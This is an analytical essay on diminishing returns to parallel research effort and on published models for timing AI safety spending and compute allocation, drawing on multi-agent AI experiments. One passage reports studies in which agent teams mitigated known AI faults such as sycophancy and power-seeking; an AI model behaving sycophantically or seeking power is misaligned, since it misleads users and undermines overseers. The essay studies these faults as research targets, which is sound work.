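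The notes to *The Mythical Man-Month* cite an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can sustain staff growth of about 30 percent a year. Faster growth strains the informal structure people communicate through. At 30 percent, staff numbers double in a little over two and a half years, and a project that wants 100 people in four years needs 35 today. F. J. Corbató of MIT adds that a long project should expect to lose 20 percent of its staff each year. If both figures apply, a project growing at the maximum rate has to absorb newcomers equal to about half its staff every year.

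Suppose a planner has a budget of 100 researcher-years, earns no interest on it and faces a constant hazard of 10 percent a year. With linear returns and no other limits, the planner would spend everything at once. With a square-root parallelization penalty, the planner starts with 20 researchers and then reduces the number by about 18 percent a year. If there is no penalty but the field starts with ten researchers and can grow by at most 30 percent a year, the planner expands it as fast as possible, reaching 36 researchers just before the budget runs out after nearly five years.

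Both schedules are gradual, but effort falls in one and rises in the other. Slow growth in a real field is therefore poor evidence of crowding. The remedies also differ. Coordinators and shared results can reduce duplication among people already working, while a limit on hiring is a reason to start recruiting before the period when the work matters most.

### When repeated work is useful

A second attempt at an approach is wasted only if the first one settles whether the approach works, and attempts often fail because of bad luck or a mistake. Suppose that in the duplication example a single attempt has a 50 percent chance of settling whether an approach works. If each of the 50 researchers tries a different approach, the group settles 25 on average. If they choose at random, it settles about 20, since some repeat attempts now succeed where others failed. The loss from poor coordination drops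 from 36 percent to 21 percent.

The US Air Force faced a version of this question when deciding how many competing development projects to fund. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) found the case for several parallel projects clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, didn't know which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. According to RAND's summary of the paper, the strategy works especially well if early work greatly reduces the uncertainty, because the sponsor can then choose among the designs with much better information.

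If N teams try independently and each succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^N

With q at 20 percent, five teams have a 67 percent chance of at least one success. Returns still diminish, since the first team adds 20 percentage points and the fifth only 8. A planner with unlimited time would run the five attempts one after another and stop at the first success, which gives the same 67 percent chance but takes only 3.4 attempts on average.

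A deadline favours running the attempts at once. If each attempt takes a year and the deadline has a 20 percent chance of arriving in each year after the first, running five attempts one at a time has only a 50 percent chance of succeeding in time. Running all five at once keeps the chance at 67 percent, because all the results are in by the end of the first year. Diminishing returns to the number of teams are not a reason to go slower here, because spreading identical attempts over several years doesn't make any of them more likely to succeed. Going slowly would help only if later teams learned enough from earlier failures to improve their chances, or if the money saved by stopping early had another use.

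Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, finds that it is worth supporting more approaches when the potential benefits are larger and each approach is less likely to succeed. Combining parallel and sequential attempts gives higher profits. For example, a planner might fund three teams this year and two more next year if all three fail.

The 67 percent figure holds only if the attempts are independent. If all five teams rely on the same mistaken assumption, they will all fail. In the extreme case where one team's failure guarantees the failure of the rest, five teams have the same 20 percent chance as one. A coordinator who wants to guard against shared failure therefore has to make sure that the teams differ in the assumptions most likely to be wrong, even if several teams work on the same problem.

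## Measurements of the parallelization penalty

Measuring η directly would require running the same research field for a year with different numbers of researchers and comparing the progress made. Nobody can do this with a human field, so economists compare countries or decades that happened to have different amounts of research. AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, allow something closer to a proper experiment. An experimenter can start the same project twice, once with ten agents and once with eighty, though few people have done so yet.

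### Estimates for whole economies

Economists have estimated λ many times, usually by relating a country's or industry's research effort to the new knowledge it produces. The average in a meta-analysis of these estimates is about 0.2. At that value, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only 15 percent, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 60 percent.

The estimates vary widely, partly because the studies measure effort differently. They are higher in studies that count research workers and lower in those that use the whole population, most of whom do no research. Errors in measuring effort tend to pull an estimated exponent towards zero, because much of the measured variation is then noise that doesn't affect output. Instrumental-variable methods, which can correct for such errors, also give higher values. The true average for economies may therefore be above 0.2. On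 the other hand, studies that cover only rich countries find lower values, and there are some signs of publication bias.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) calculates that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips every two years, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This fall in output per researcher doesn't measure crowding, because the same history fits any value of λ.

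Chip density kept growing at the same rate while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. If λ is 1, effective research effort also rose 18-fold, so each doubling became 18 times harder. If λ is 0.5, effective effort rose only 4.2-fold. If λ is 0.2, it rose 1.8-fold, so each doubling became only 1.8 times harder and most of the extra work was lost to crowding. Dividing progress by the number of researchers, the obvious way to calculate productivity, amounts to assuming that λ is 1.

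The best evidence about which explanation is right would come from a case where research effort changed quickly, before the stock of knowledge had changed much.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

The US government came close to running this experiment between 1998 and 2003, when it raised the yearly budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. After adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research, this was an increase of 66 percent. With linear returns, the field's yearly output of knowledge should also have risen by 66 percent by 2003. With η = 0.5 it should have risen by 29 percent, and with η = 0.2 by 11 percent.

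In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) found no clear evidence that more funding increased research output. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999. Biology and medicine didn't gain a larger share of American scientific articles, although they received a larger share of the money for basic research. The paper also cites a comparison of scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. Winning made only a small difference to how much a scientist published, though the difference was larger for younger scientists.

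A two-thirds increase in the number of papers would have been hard to miss. An 11 percent increase over five years is only about 2 percent a year, which could easily be masked by the normal growth of publishing. At face value, the episode is therefore evidence against linear returns, but it doesn't show whether the penalty is moderate or severe.

Even that conclusion is shaky. As Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge, nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and a count of papers doesn't measure their quality. Some of the work funded by the 2003 budget would have been published years later. Foundations and other agencies also fund biomedical research, so the field's total budget may have grown by less than 66 percent.

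A bigger problem is that the number of researchers grew far less than the budget. During the doubling, the number of postdoctoral researchers in biology grew by 18 percent and the number of senior faculty in the life sciences by 13 percent. If researchers had been as productive as before, their output would have grown by roughly 13 to 18 percent, so papers could have grown slowly without any crowding among researchers. Part of the money also went into higher prices, since the same budget increase comes to 76 percent when adjusted for consumer prices instead of research costs. Freeman and Van Reenen note that if the supply of scientists responds slowly, extra funding first raises their pay and only later the amount of research.

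A planner should still count this as diminishing returns within a year when measuring effort in dollars, but not when measuring it in researchers, because the people who did join may have been as productive as everyone else.

Freeman and Van Reenen think the speed of the increase was part of the trouble. The problem they describe is an adjustment cost rather than a parallelization penalty. They assume that building five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one, which would make gradual growth the least disruptive way to enlarge a field permanently.

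The end of rapid budget growth was disruptive too. The NIH budget barely grew after 2003, and by 2007 inflation had reduced its value to 6.6 percent below its 2004 level. Scientists responded by writing more proposals, and applications per award for the NIH's main type of grant rose from 3.3 in 2003 to 4.8 in 2006. A bang-bang schedule would deliberately cause disruption both when spending surges and when it stops, and the function g(x) includes neither effect.

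### Finished projects by teams of AI agents

A team of AI agents can grow without years of recruitment and training, so it avoids most of these complications. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote it in 11 days in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger job, a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which finished the job in 24 days.

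Both projects show that dozens of agents can work usefully on one job at the same time, but neither can establish η without a comparison across team sizes. Suppose the Fermat team, which finished in 11 days, had 50 agents. A single agent would have needed 550 days if returns were linear, but only 78 days if output rose with the square root of the number of agents. Nobody ran the project with a single agent, so we can't tell which of these is closer to the truth.

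*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports on a second proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by a much larger team. The two efforts differed in many ways besides the number of agents.

| | September proof | November proof |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens (the units of text a model writes) | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
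| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Model | Research model comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, a platform built for formalizing mathematics | General tools and a shared database |
| Human direction | Occasional high-level instructions | None during the run |
| Special starting material | None from an earlier complete proof | 60 statements to prove, definitions and 47 lemmas already proved in September |

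The second team was about 9.2 times as fast. If the first had 50 agents, then 20 times as many agents gave 9.2 times the speed, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.74. But the second team used only a third as many tokens in total, so it used about 3.1 times as many tokens per hour. If effort is measured in tokens per hour, the exponent is near 2, which would mean strongly increasing returns. Neither exponent is an estimate of η, because the second team also had a newer model and a head start.

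The November run shows that coordination needn't overwhelm a very large team. One agent assigned work to the others, and they claimed tasks and shared notes through the database. On Brooks's reasoning, a thousand agents, which form 499,500 pairs, might otherwise have spent all their time talking. Lean also made it possible to check each contribution without asking its author. Safety researchers rarely have such a reliable way to check one another's results.

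Some apparent limits on team size came from the equipment. When Martin's team ran its agents on one shared machine, more than half of the attempts with 100 agents ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, and the team had to stop or restart them. Giving every agent its own virtual machine solved the problem. Measurements on the shared machine would have shown a severe parallelization penalty at 100 agents, caused by a scarce complement that money could buy.

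How a team organizes its work matters as much. Anthropic's early attempts at the theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, which maintains a graph of the statements and their dependencies. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, compared two ways of organizing a swarm of agents that had to build the database program SQLite from its documentation. In one comparison with the same models and time budget, the new swarm scored 80 percent on a hidden set of tests in four hours, while the old one went so badly wrong that Cursor had to pause it before the second hour. An exponent measured on either swarm would therefore partly reflect how Cursor's software organizes the agents.

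### Experiments that change the size of the team

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more direct test. Each swarm of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. The experimenters repeated this with five models and tracked the share of proposed code changes that the agents merged into the common version.

The share of proposed changes that were merged fell as the swarms grew, steeply so for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In the 80-agent runs, these models proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but merged few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by keeping each agent to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, merged most of its changes while also sharing a lot of code.

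The total number of merged changes can rise even as the share merged falls. If every agent proposes the same number of changes, and ten agents merge 90 percent of theirs while 80 agents merge 45 percent, then eight times as many agents merge four times as many changes, an exponent of about 0.67. Merged changes are also a poor measure of progress here, since all the games were bad. The experiment is better evidence that the penalty depends on the model, and that an estimate from early 2026 may already have been out of date by summer.

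The same work includes a task in which agents hardly depend on one another. A swarm of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws, and Anthropic compared them with agents that worked independently on assigned sections of code. The swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the code assigned to the independent agents. Within that code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw, so coordination neither wasted nor saved much effort. Anthropic didn't vary the size of the swarm, so the result doesn't show how many more flaws a second group of 45 would have found.

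*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares 180 combinations of agents, tasks and ways of coordinating, with equal budgets so that a larger team can't do better just by using more computing power. Extra agents helped on some tasks that divide easily, but could seriously hurt performance on tasks whose steps must be done in order. A formula based on the task and the team accounted for only about half of the variation in performance, so a planner who knows both still can't predict the penalty with much confidence.

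*AI-Supervisor* (2026) describes a smaller test in which one, three, five or seven agents looked for gaps in existing research on ten tasks. The best result scored about 4 regardless of the number of agents. The average score rose from 2.97 with one agent to 3.39 with three, then fell to 3.19 with seven. The system keeps only findings on which the agents broadly agree, so additional agents acted partly as reviewers, and the number of gaps per task fell from 6.2 to 3.9. The severe crowding these figures seem to show therefore can't be assumed for agents that each pursue their own research.

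### Automated safety researchers and the same few ideas

Two 2026 experiments used teams of AI agents to do safety research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong AI model using only the judgments of a weaker one. Humans would face a similar problem in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Each method's score is the share of the performance gap it closes between the weak model (0) and a strong model trained on correct answers (1).

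Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. The main comparison was between two teams of nine agents. In one, each agent was assigned a different research direction to start with. Agents in the other team chose their own directions and soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as having a model train on its own answers. The team with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher score.

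The duplication model predicts this pattern, in which a coordinator makes the same number of researchers more productive. Wen and colleagues suggest that running thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. That would require a very small parallelization penalty, which their experiment didn't test, and few serial steps. A single training run in their setup takes up to two hours, so an afternoon leaves time for only a few rounds in which agents learn from earlier results.

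*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an experiment in which five agents at a time worked on each of ten known faults in AI models. The agents could read one another's results on a shared forum, but their ideas still converged. Of the methods for reducing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, 98 percent trained the model on better answers it had generated itself. For power-seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one of two answers over the other.

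Convergence seems to have done less harm here. The breadth of the agents' ideas didn't correlate with how much they improved the models, and giving the five agents different ideas from human researchers didn't help. On two of the ten faults, the agents switched to another type of method once it performed better. Five agents that refine the same method, each building on the others' latest results, may be dividing the work sensibly, since they duplicate effort only if they try the same refinements.

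Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the forum. On sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score with the forum, and 17.1 percent without it. In a separate comparison, removing the initial literature survey lowered the result from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. Each figure comes from a single run. The two runs with nothing removed differ by about six points, as much as the forum's apparent effect, so the benefit of sharing results could be partly or entirely noise.

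Sharing results can keep researchers from repeating each other's experiments, but it can also lead them to work on the same approach. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), two agents ran about 10,000 machine-learning experiments. They explored differently at first, then converged on the same model design because a shared leaderboard favoured it. Instructions that reserved part of the work for diverse ideas periodically led them to explore again.

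Identical agents are especially prone to making the same choices. In one of Anthropic's swarms, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name. In another, each agent had to build something impressive. More than half built one of two types of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect that shared training may make the work of AI researchers more correlated than that of humans. If so, a thousand copies of one model could provide much less protection against a shared mistake than a thousand people.

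The experiments so far are likely to understate the parallelization penalty for research without a quick, reliable score, although nobody has measured the penalty for that kind of work. Chen's agents had such a score, so they could see when an approach had stopped working and move to another. Without one, agents developing a theory of how AI systems might deceive their developers could all make the same error for months without noticing.

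Measuring the penalty directly on scored problems would be fairly cheap. At the $22 per agent-hour that Wen and colleagues paid, three 89-hour runs for each of three teams, with 3, 9 and 27 agents, would cost about $230,000. The teams would need the same model, tools and starting material. They would also need a harder problem, because a team that already scores 0.97 has almost no room to improve. If a team twice as large scored 0.985, the exponent calculated from the scores would be close to zero, even though the larger team had halved the remaining gap.

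### Using one exponent in place of another

The estimate of 0.2 for whole economies, the exponent for a field and the speed of the Fermat teams measure different things. Over decades, an economy can train supervisors, build laboratories and open new fields as its number of researchers grows. All of these are nearly fixed within a single year, so λ should be higher than η for one year. But economists measure research effort poorly, and researchers who join later may be less productive for reasons other than crowding. Both can lower the estimate of λ, so no simple rule converts between λ and η.

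The speed-up of a project concerns a fixed amount of work, whereas extra researchers in a field can start on other problems.

In the earlier example of Amdahl's law, with a tenth of the work serial, 100 workers were 9.2 times as fast as one, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.48. If a field has hundreds of equally useful projects like this, each small enough for one agent, a planner with 100 agents can put each on a different project and get 100 times as much done as with one agent. The exponent for the field is then 1, and a planner who used 0.48 would expect only about 9 times as much.

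To see the cost, take the earlier fund that earns 5 percent a year and faces a constant hazard of 37 percent, and let k again be the share of the fund that the planner spends each year. For a fund of one unit, a planner who spends that share ends up with an expected research stock of

k^η/(h − η·r + η·k)

where η is the true exponent. The next table compares this with the best possible result.

| Exponent the planner assumes | Yearly rate of spending | Share of the best result if η is really 0.5 | Share if η is really 1 |
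|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, the average for economies | 45% of the fund | 98% | 58% |
| 0.48, from the speed-up of one project | 67% of the fund | Almost 100% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 325% of the fund | 76% | 91% |

If returns are linear, the planner should spend everything at once. A planner who instead relies on the figure from one project's speed-up loses about a third of the attainable knowledge, because the deadline often arrives while much of the money is still in the fund. One who uses the average for economies loses 42 percent. But if η is 0.5, either figure leads to almost the best schedule.

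The exponents in models of safety research, such as Cook and Corlouer's 0.3 and Gan's square roots, are judgments, not measurements. Choosing between 0.3 and 0.5 would change little in this example. Assuming a large penalty where returns are nearly linear, or the reverse, would be a more serious mistake, and no existing measurement rules out either mistake for safety research.

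## What published models of safety spending assume and recommend

Most published models of safety spending combine several kinds of diminishing returns, so a gradual schedule in their results doesn't by itself show that crowding among researchers drives the advice. Cook and Corlouer's model includes both a penalty on each year's spending and an S-shaped success function, and Gan's adds the value that customers get from computing power. One can find out which curve matters by replacing the curves in the equations with straight lines, one at a time.

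### Money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer imagine a single funder who controls all the philanthropic money for reducing AI risk, about $4 billion in 2022. The funder spends on research, which covers technical knowledge, skilled people and safe AI models, and on influence, which means some control over how companies develop AGI. With their best guesses filled in, and with yearly spending x_R and x_I in millions of dollars, the three stocks change as follows:

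M′ = r·M − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03·R

I′ = c·x_I^0.2·I^0.3 − 0.25·I

Research goes out of date at 3 percent a year, while influence fades at 25 percent a year but makes further influence easier to gain. The amount of influence a dollar buys, c, falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02, as more groups compete for the attention of AI developers. The interest rate starts at 20 percent, roughly the recent growth rate of the effective altruism community's funds, and declines towards 8.5 percent. The chance of success is an S-shaped function of a weighted combination of research, R, and influence, I.

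The maximum principle gives each stock a price. Writing v_R for the price of research and v_M for the price of money, the best rate of research spending satisfies the first-order condition

0.3·v_R·x_R^(−0.7) = v_M

The left side is what another dollar a year adds through research. It falls as spending rises, so exactly one rate satisfies the condition, and that rate is the best one. This depends on the exponent being below 1. With an exponent of exactly 1, the condition would be v_R = v_M, which doesn't contain spending and is the switching function set to zero. With an exponent above 1, the rate that satisfies the condition would be the worst one.

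Even with exponents below 1, a schedule that meets the condition may not be the best overall, because the S-curve can create several schedules that no small change improves. Cook and Corlouer warn that their numerical method doesn't always find the best of them.

The exponents are quick guesses by Cook, who reports spending at least five minutes on each parameter and sometimes no more. The 90 percent intervals are 0.1 to 0.6 for research and 0.1 to 0.5 for influence. Cook explains that the research figure implies the best fifth of a year's spending produces about 60 percent of that year's progress.

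That explanation is more about the quality of projects than about researchers getting in each other's way. If new excellent projects appear every year, a funder who spends too much in one year has to accept poor ones, so spreading the money out helps. But if excellent projects remain available until someone funds them, a funder who spends slowly funds the same projects later. Returns then diminish with total spending, and a curve on each year's spending misrepresents them.

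### Spending 5 to 35 percent a year

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three levels of difficulty and three forecasts. They defined difficulty by the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 and by how steeply that chance rises as research and influence accumulate. The table gives the approximate average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
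|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

All of these rates exceed their estimate of actual spending at the time, which was at most 3 percent a year.

The S-curve is probably why the bottom row contains both the fastest and the slowest spending. A funder who starts far down the curve and expects AGI in 2050 has time to let the money grow before pushing for the steep part. A funder who expects AGI in 2030 would reach the steep part too late by waiting. A fund ten times as large raises the discounted chance of success from 0.32 to 0.67, and one a tenth as large lowers it to 0.09. The larger fund spends at a much higher rate because it can reach the steep part quickly. By contrast, under the power-law schedule with a straight-line Q, the size of the budget changes only the scale of spending.

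In the medium case, the best schedule raises the objective by at least 39 percent with a 2030 median and by 15 percent with a 2040 median, compared with spending a constant 4 percent a year. In the hard case with a 2050 median, the gain is under 2 percent.

A later Monte Carlo analysis repeatedly draws nearly all the parameters at random and compares simple spending rules by their average performance. The best constant rule spends 4 to 6 percent of capital a year. If the rate can change once, in 2030, the best rule spends about 8 percent a year before then and about 6 percent afterwards. Cook describes these results as preliminary because they use few samples. They also assume that the funder can spend some money at the last minute, after a clear sign that AGI is near. Without that option, the recommended rates would probably be higher.

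The Monte Carlo result is weak evidence about whether to spread the work. The search compared only rules that spend a fixed share of the fund each year. All such rules spend gradually, so the search could not have returned a single burst, whatever the exponents were.

### Changing the exponents

For a more direct test, Cook and Corlouer solved the model again with both exponents halved, to 0.15 and 0.1, and with both raised by half, to 0.45 and 0.3. Higher exponents led to faster spending, which they found unsurprising.

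A smaller parallelization penalty doesn't always favor faster spending. For a fund with a power-law penalty, a linear Q and a constant hazard, the best share to spend each year is (h − η·r)/(1−η), where h is the hazard, r is the interest rate, and a higher η means a smaller penalty. This share rises with η only if the hazard exceeds the interest rate. If the interest rate is higher, as it may well be in a model where it starts at 20 percent, a smaller penalty leads the planner to spend a smaller share each year.

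Changing the exponent between runs also changes more than the penalty. As the equations stand, $100 million of research spending in a year buys 2.0 units of research at an exponent of 0.15, 4.0 at 0.3 and 7.9 at 0.45. Raising the exponent therefore reduces crowding, but it also makes money far more effective and moves the funder to a different part of the S-curve. A cleaner test would rescale the units in each run so that a typical year's spending always bought the same amount of research. Any remaining change in the schedule would then come from the penalty.

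In two separate runs, Cook and Corlouer changed α_R, the exponent on the existing research stock rather than on the year's spending. The default is zero, and they tried −0.5 ("highly serial") and 0.5 ("highly parallelizable"). Both values led to faster spending than the default. Cook and Corlouer had expected this for 0.5 but not for −0.5, and they left the explanation to later work.

The units are again part of the difficulty. With a stock of 25 units, an exponent of −0.5 divides each year's progress by five and an exponent of 0.5 multiplies it by five, so money is 25 times as effective in the second run. Apart from the effect of research going out of date, α_R can also be absorbed into the success function by measuring knowledge on a different scale, as with the exponent φ in the idea production function. A planner who believes that researchers hinder one another should change the 0.3 rather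 than α_R.

Cook and Corlouer's appendix contains a second model in which the funder builds up a single stock of skills, people, trust and some kinds of knowledge, then converts it into direct work in periods they call crunch time. The conversion again has an exponent of 0.3, and direct work loses value quickly. If the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, the funder converts at most about 3 percent of the stock a year in the near term. If the median is 2030, the funder converts between 5 and 10 percent. The funder crunches most heavily after the most likely date of AGI, because the stock grows so fast that waiting remains worthwhile even as the danger of being late increases.

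### Trammell's criticism

In comments on the model, Trammell thought its general approach was largely right for someone who could allocate the entire AI safety budget, but that its mistakes were large enough to make the numerical conclusions unreliable. One mistake involved the "fire alarm", a period shortly before AGI when the funder knows AGI is coming and can spend some of the remaining money. In the model, the relative value of spending before and after the alarm depended on the units used for money.

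The problem comes from giving the two periods different exponents. Cook and Corlouer use 0.3 for research before the alarm and 0.05 after it, intending to make late research much less productive. The table shows what spending $100 million a year buys in each period, ignoring the effect of the existing stock.

| Unit of money | Before the alarm, exponent 0.3 | After the alarm, exponent 0.05 | Ratio, before to after |
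|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 251 | 2.5 | 100 |
| Millions of dollars | 4.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Billions of dollars | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.56 |

The rows differ only in the unit of measurement, but the unit changes whether early or late spending is more productive. Early spending is a hundred times as productive as late spending when both are measured in dollars, but less productive when both are measured in billions of dollars, which is the opposite of what the lower exponent was meant to represent.

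Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after the alarm, so the error doesn't affect them. The model also measures money in millions and starts with thousands of millions, which avoids the reversal in the bottom row. For a future version, Cook proposed using the same exponent in both periods and multiplying the later period's term by a constant, giving k·x^η. This works because a change of units then multiplies both terms by the same factor.

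The reply answers this objection for the 5 to 35 percent recommendations. The objection also does not apply to the Monte Carlo analysis, which includes late spending but uses the same exponents before and after the fire alarm. It does apply to some of the other runs, in which a fire alarm that lets the funder spend 10 percent of the money over six months raises the objective by 36 percent. That figure would change if the model counted money in dollars.

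Trammell's other objection is that a donor who controls only part of the budget has to consider how other donors will respond. This turns the optimization into a game, which is how Trammell's own work on patient giving treats it. If other funders cut their spending whenever one donor spends more, a donor who tries to relieve crowding in a busy year may change very little. Cook thought a single funder was a good enough approximation, since the main donors share the goal of avoiding an AI catastrophe.

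### Three uses of computing power

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* belongs to a newer group of models, in which an AI company divides computing power rather than a fund dividing money. Gan considers an 18-month takeoff period that begins with AI able to automate software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts. The company starts with 50 percent of its computing power in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. A regulator chooses how to change these shares to minimize the risk of catastrophe, without reducing service to customers too much or delaying any stage of development by more than a year.

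The speed of safety learning, relative to its speed at the usual share s₀ = 5 percent, is

y(s) = ½ + ½·√(s/s₀)

where s is the share of computing power for safety research. This is g(x) with a constant added, because half of the usual learning continues without dedicated computing power. The danger at each moment is proportional to e^(−R), where R is the stock of safety knowledge, so every unit of knowledge removes the same fraction of the danger that remains.

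Let i be the customers' share, and b(t)·√i the value of the service it provides. Let A(t) be the total hazard of catastrophe still ahead at date t, σ the knowledge gained per month at the usual safety share, and β the price the regulator puts on lost service. At an interior optimum, a little more computing power must be worth the same in safety research as in serving customers:

A(t)·σ·y′(s) = β·b(t)/(2√i)

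Substituting the slope of y, which is 1/(4·√(s₀·s)), and squaring gives

s/i = [A(t)·σ / (2·√s₀·β·b(t))]²

Computing power must also have equal value in capability research, but the ratio of computing power used for safety to that used for customers doesn't depend on this.

The ratio falls over time because the hazard still ahead, A(t), shrinks while b(t) rises. The company's total computing power doubles every six months, and better models raise the value of service further. In Gan's scenario, growth in computing power alone, after discounting, makes the ratio fall by at least 10 percent a month. Safety productivity would have to more than triple over the takeoff period to reverse this.

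The regulator in the main scenario can take up to 11.5 percent of the value that customers would have received during the takeoff period. The next table gives the chance of catastrophe when customers pay for all the extra safety research.

| Rule | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No extra safety research | 75.0% |
| Constant safety share of 14.8% | 57.7% |
| One change of shares during the takeoff | 52.1% |
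| Six stages | 51.1% |
| Twelve stages | 51.0% |

A single change in safety research's share of computing power provides most of the benefit of good timing. Under the rule in the third row, that share is about 26 percent for the first 12 months and returns to 5 percent for the last six. A smoother decline gains only another percentage point, so a regulator loses little if it can't adjust the shares continually.

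Gan took the 75 percent starting chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would reduce that chance to 40 percent. Both figures are judgments rather than estimates, and Gan also assumed the shape of y. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent, the same kind of rule lowers it to about 14 percent. The advice to start early holds in both cases, but the size of the benefit depends entirely on the inputs.

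The front-loading also depends on how the regulator values customers' losses. Gan's service budget counts a unit of lost service equally at every date, apart from a small discount. In earlier growth models by Jones and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, people value extra consumption less as they become richer, so society moves resources towards safety over time. Gan notes that a regulator who valued AI services in that way could come to a different conclusion about timing.

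### Making safety research linear

Gan doesn't solve the model with linear safety learning, but the equal-value condition shows what would happen. Replace the square root with a straight line:

y(s) = ½ + ½·s/s₀

Its slope is 1/(2·s₀), whatever the share. The condition then determines the customers' share without mentioning s:

√i = β·s₀·b(t)/(A(t)·σ)

Safety research gets the computing power that customers and capability research don't use. Customers receive some because the first units they get are extremely valuable and later ones less so. The planner's optimum can therefore be interior even when adding safety researchers never makes the others less productive.

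The table compares the safety share in the two versions when knowledge becomes more or less valuable, ignoring Gan's minimum shares. Capability research keeps its 50 percent, and the values are set so that the square-root version gives the usual split of 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. In the last column, the value of customer service is also a straight line, drawn to match the original curve at a share of 45 percent.

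| Value of safety knowledge | Both curved | Linear learning, curved service | Both linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 1.4% | 5.0% | 0% |
| As assumed | 5.0% | 38.8% | any share from 0 to 50% |
| Twice as high | 15.4% | 47.2% | 50% |

With linear returns to learning (the middle column), the split is interior in all three rows but much closer to a corner than with square-root returns. Doubling the value of knowledge leaves customers with less than 3 percent of computing power, compared with about 35 percent under square-root returns. At a quarter of the assumed value, linear learning would give safety research nothing. When both returns are linear, the split jumps from one extreme to the other, and the middle row is a knife-edge case.

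The timing also remains gradual. In the linear version, the customers' share rises by at least 12 percent a month, for the same reasons that the ratio fell before. If customers started with 11 percent, their share would return to 45 percent within about 13 months, while safety research would decline steadily from 39 percent to 5 percent. The schedule would become bang-bang only if customer service were linear too. The regulator would then hold customers at their minimum until the service budget ran out, and then restore their usual share.

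Gan tests a case where the value of customer service is linear in computing power, though learning follows a square root and shares are constant. The best constant rule then leaves a 64.7 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 57.7 percent when service value follows a square root. The difference arises because less computing power is available for safety, not because of crowding. A budget of 11.5 percent of service value lets the regulator cut the customers' share from 45 to 35 percent if value follows a square root, but only to about 40 percent if value is linear.

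The penalty in y does affect whether to slow capability research. Taking computing power from capability research delays the most dangerous models, which gives safety researchers more months to learn. Those months are worth relatively more if extra computing power speeds up safety learning only a little. Under Gan's main assumptions, customers are the cheaper source of computing power if they can use everything that capability research releases once the takeoff ends. When the exponent in y falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the two sources cost about the same. If nine-tenths of learning needs no dedicated computing power, slowing capability research is the cheaper source, however much of the released computing power customers can use.

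### Why one policy puts all computing power into safety first

In Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the company devotes all its computing power to safety research for up to a year before resuming development. The learning function is the same concave y as before, so linear returns can't explain this policy, even though it looks like the corner solution of a linear model.

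The paper starts from two promises a regulator might make: that the monthly hazard of catastrophe will never exceed a ceiling of about 0.05, and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from operating the final model alone would be about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard almost six times within 30 months, which is the 18 months of normal development plus the 12 months of allowed delay.

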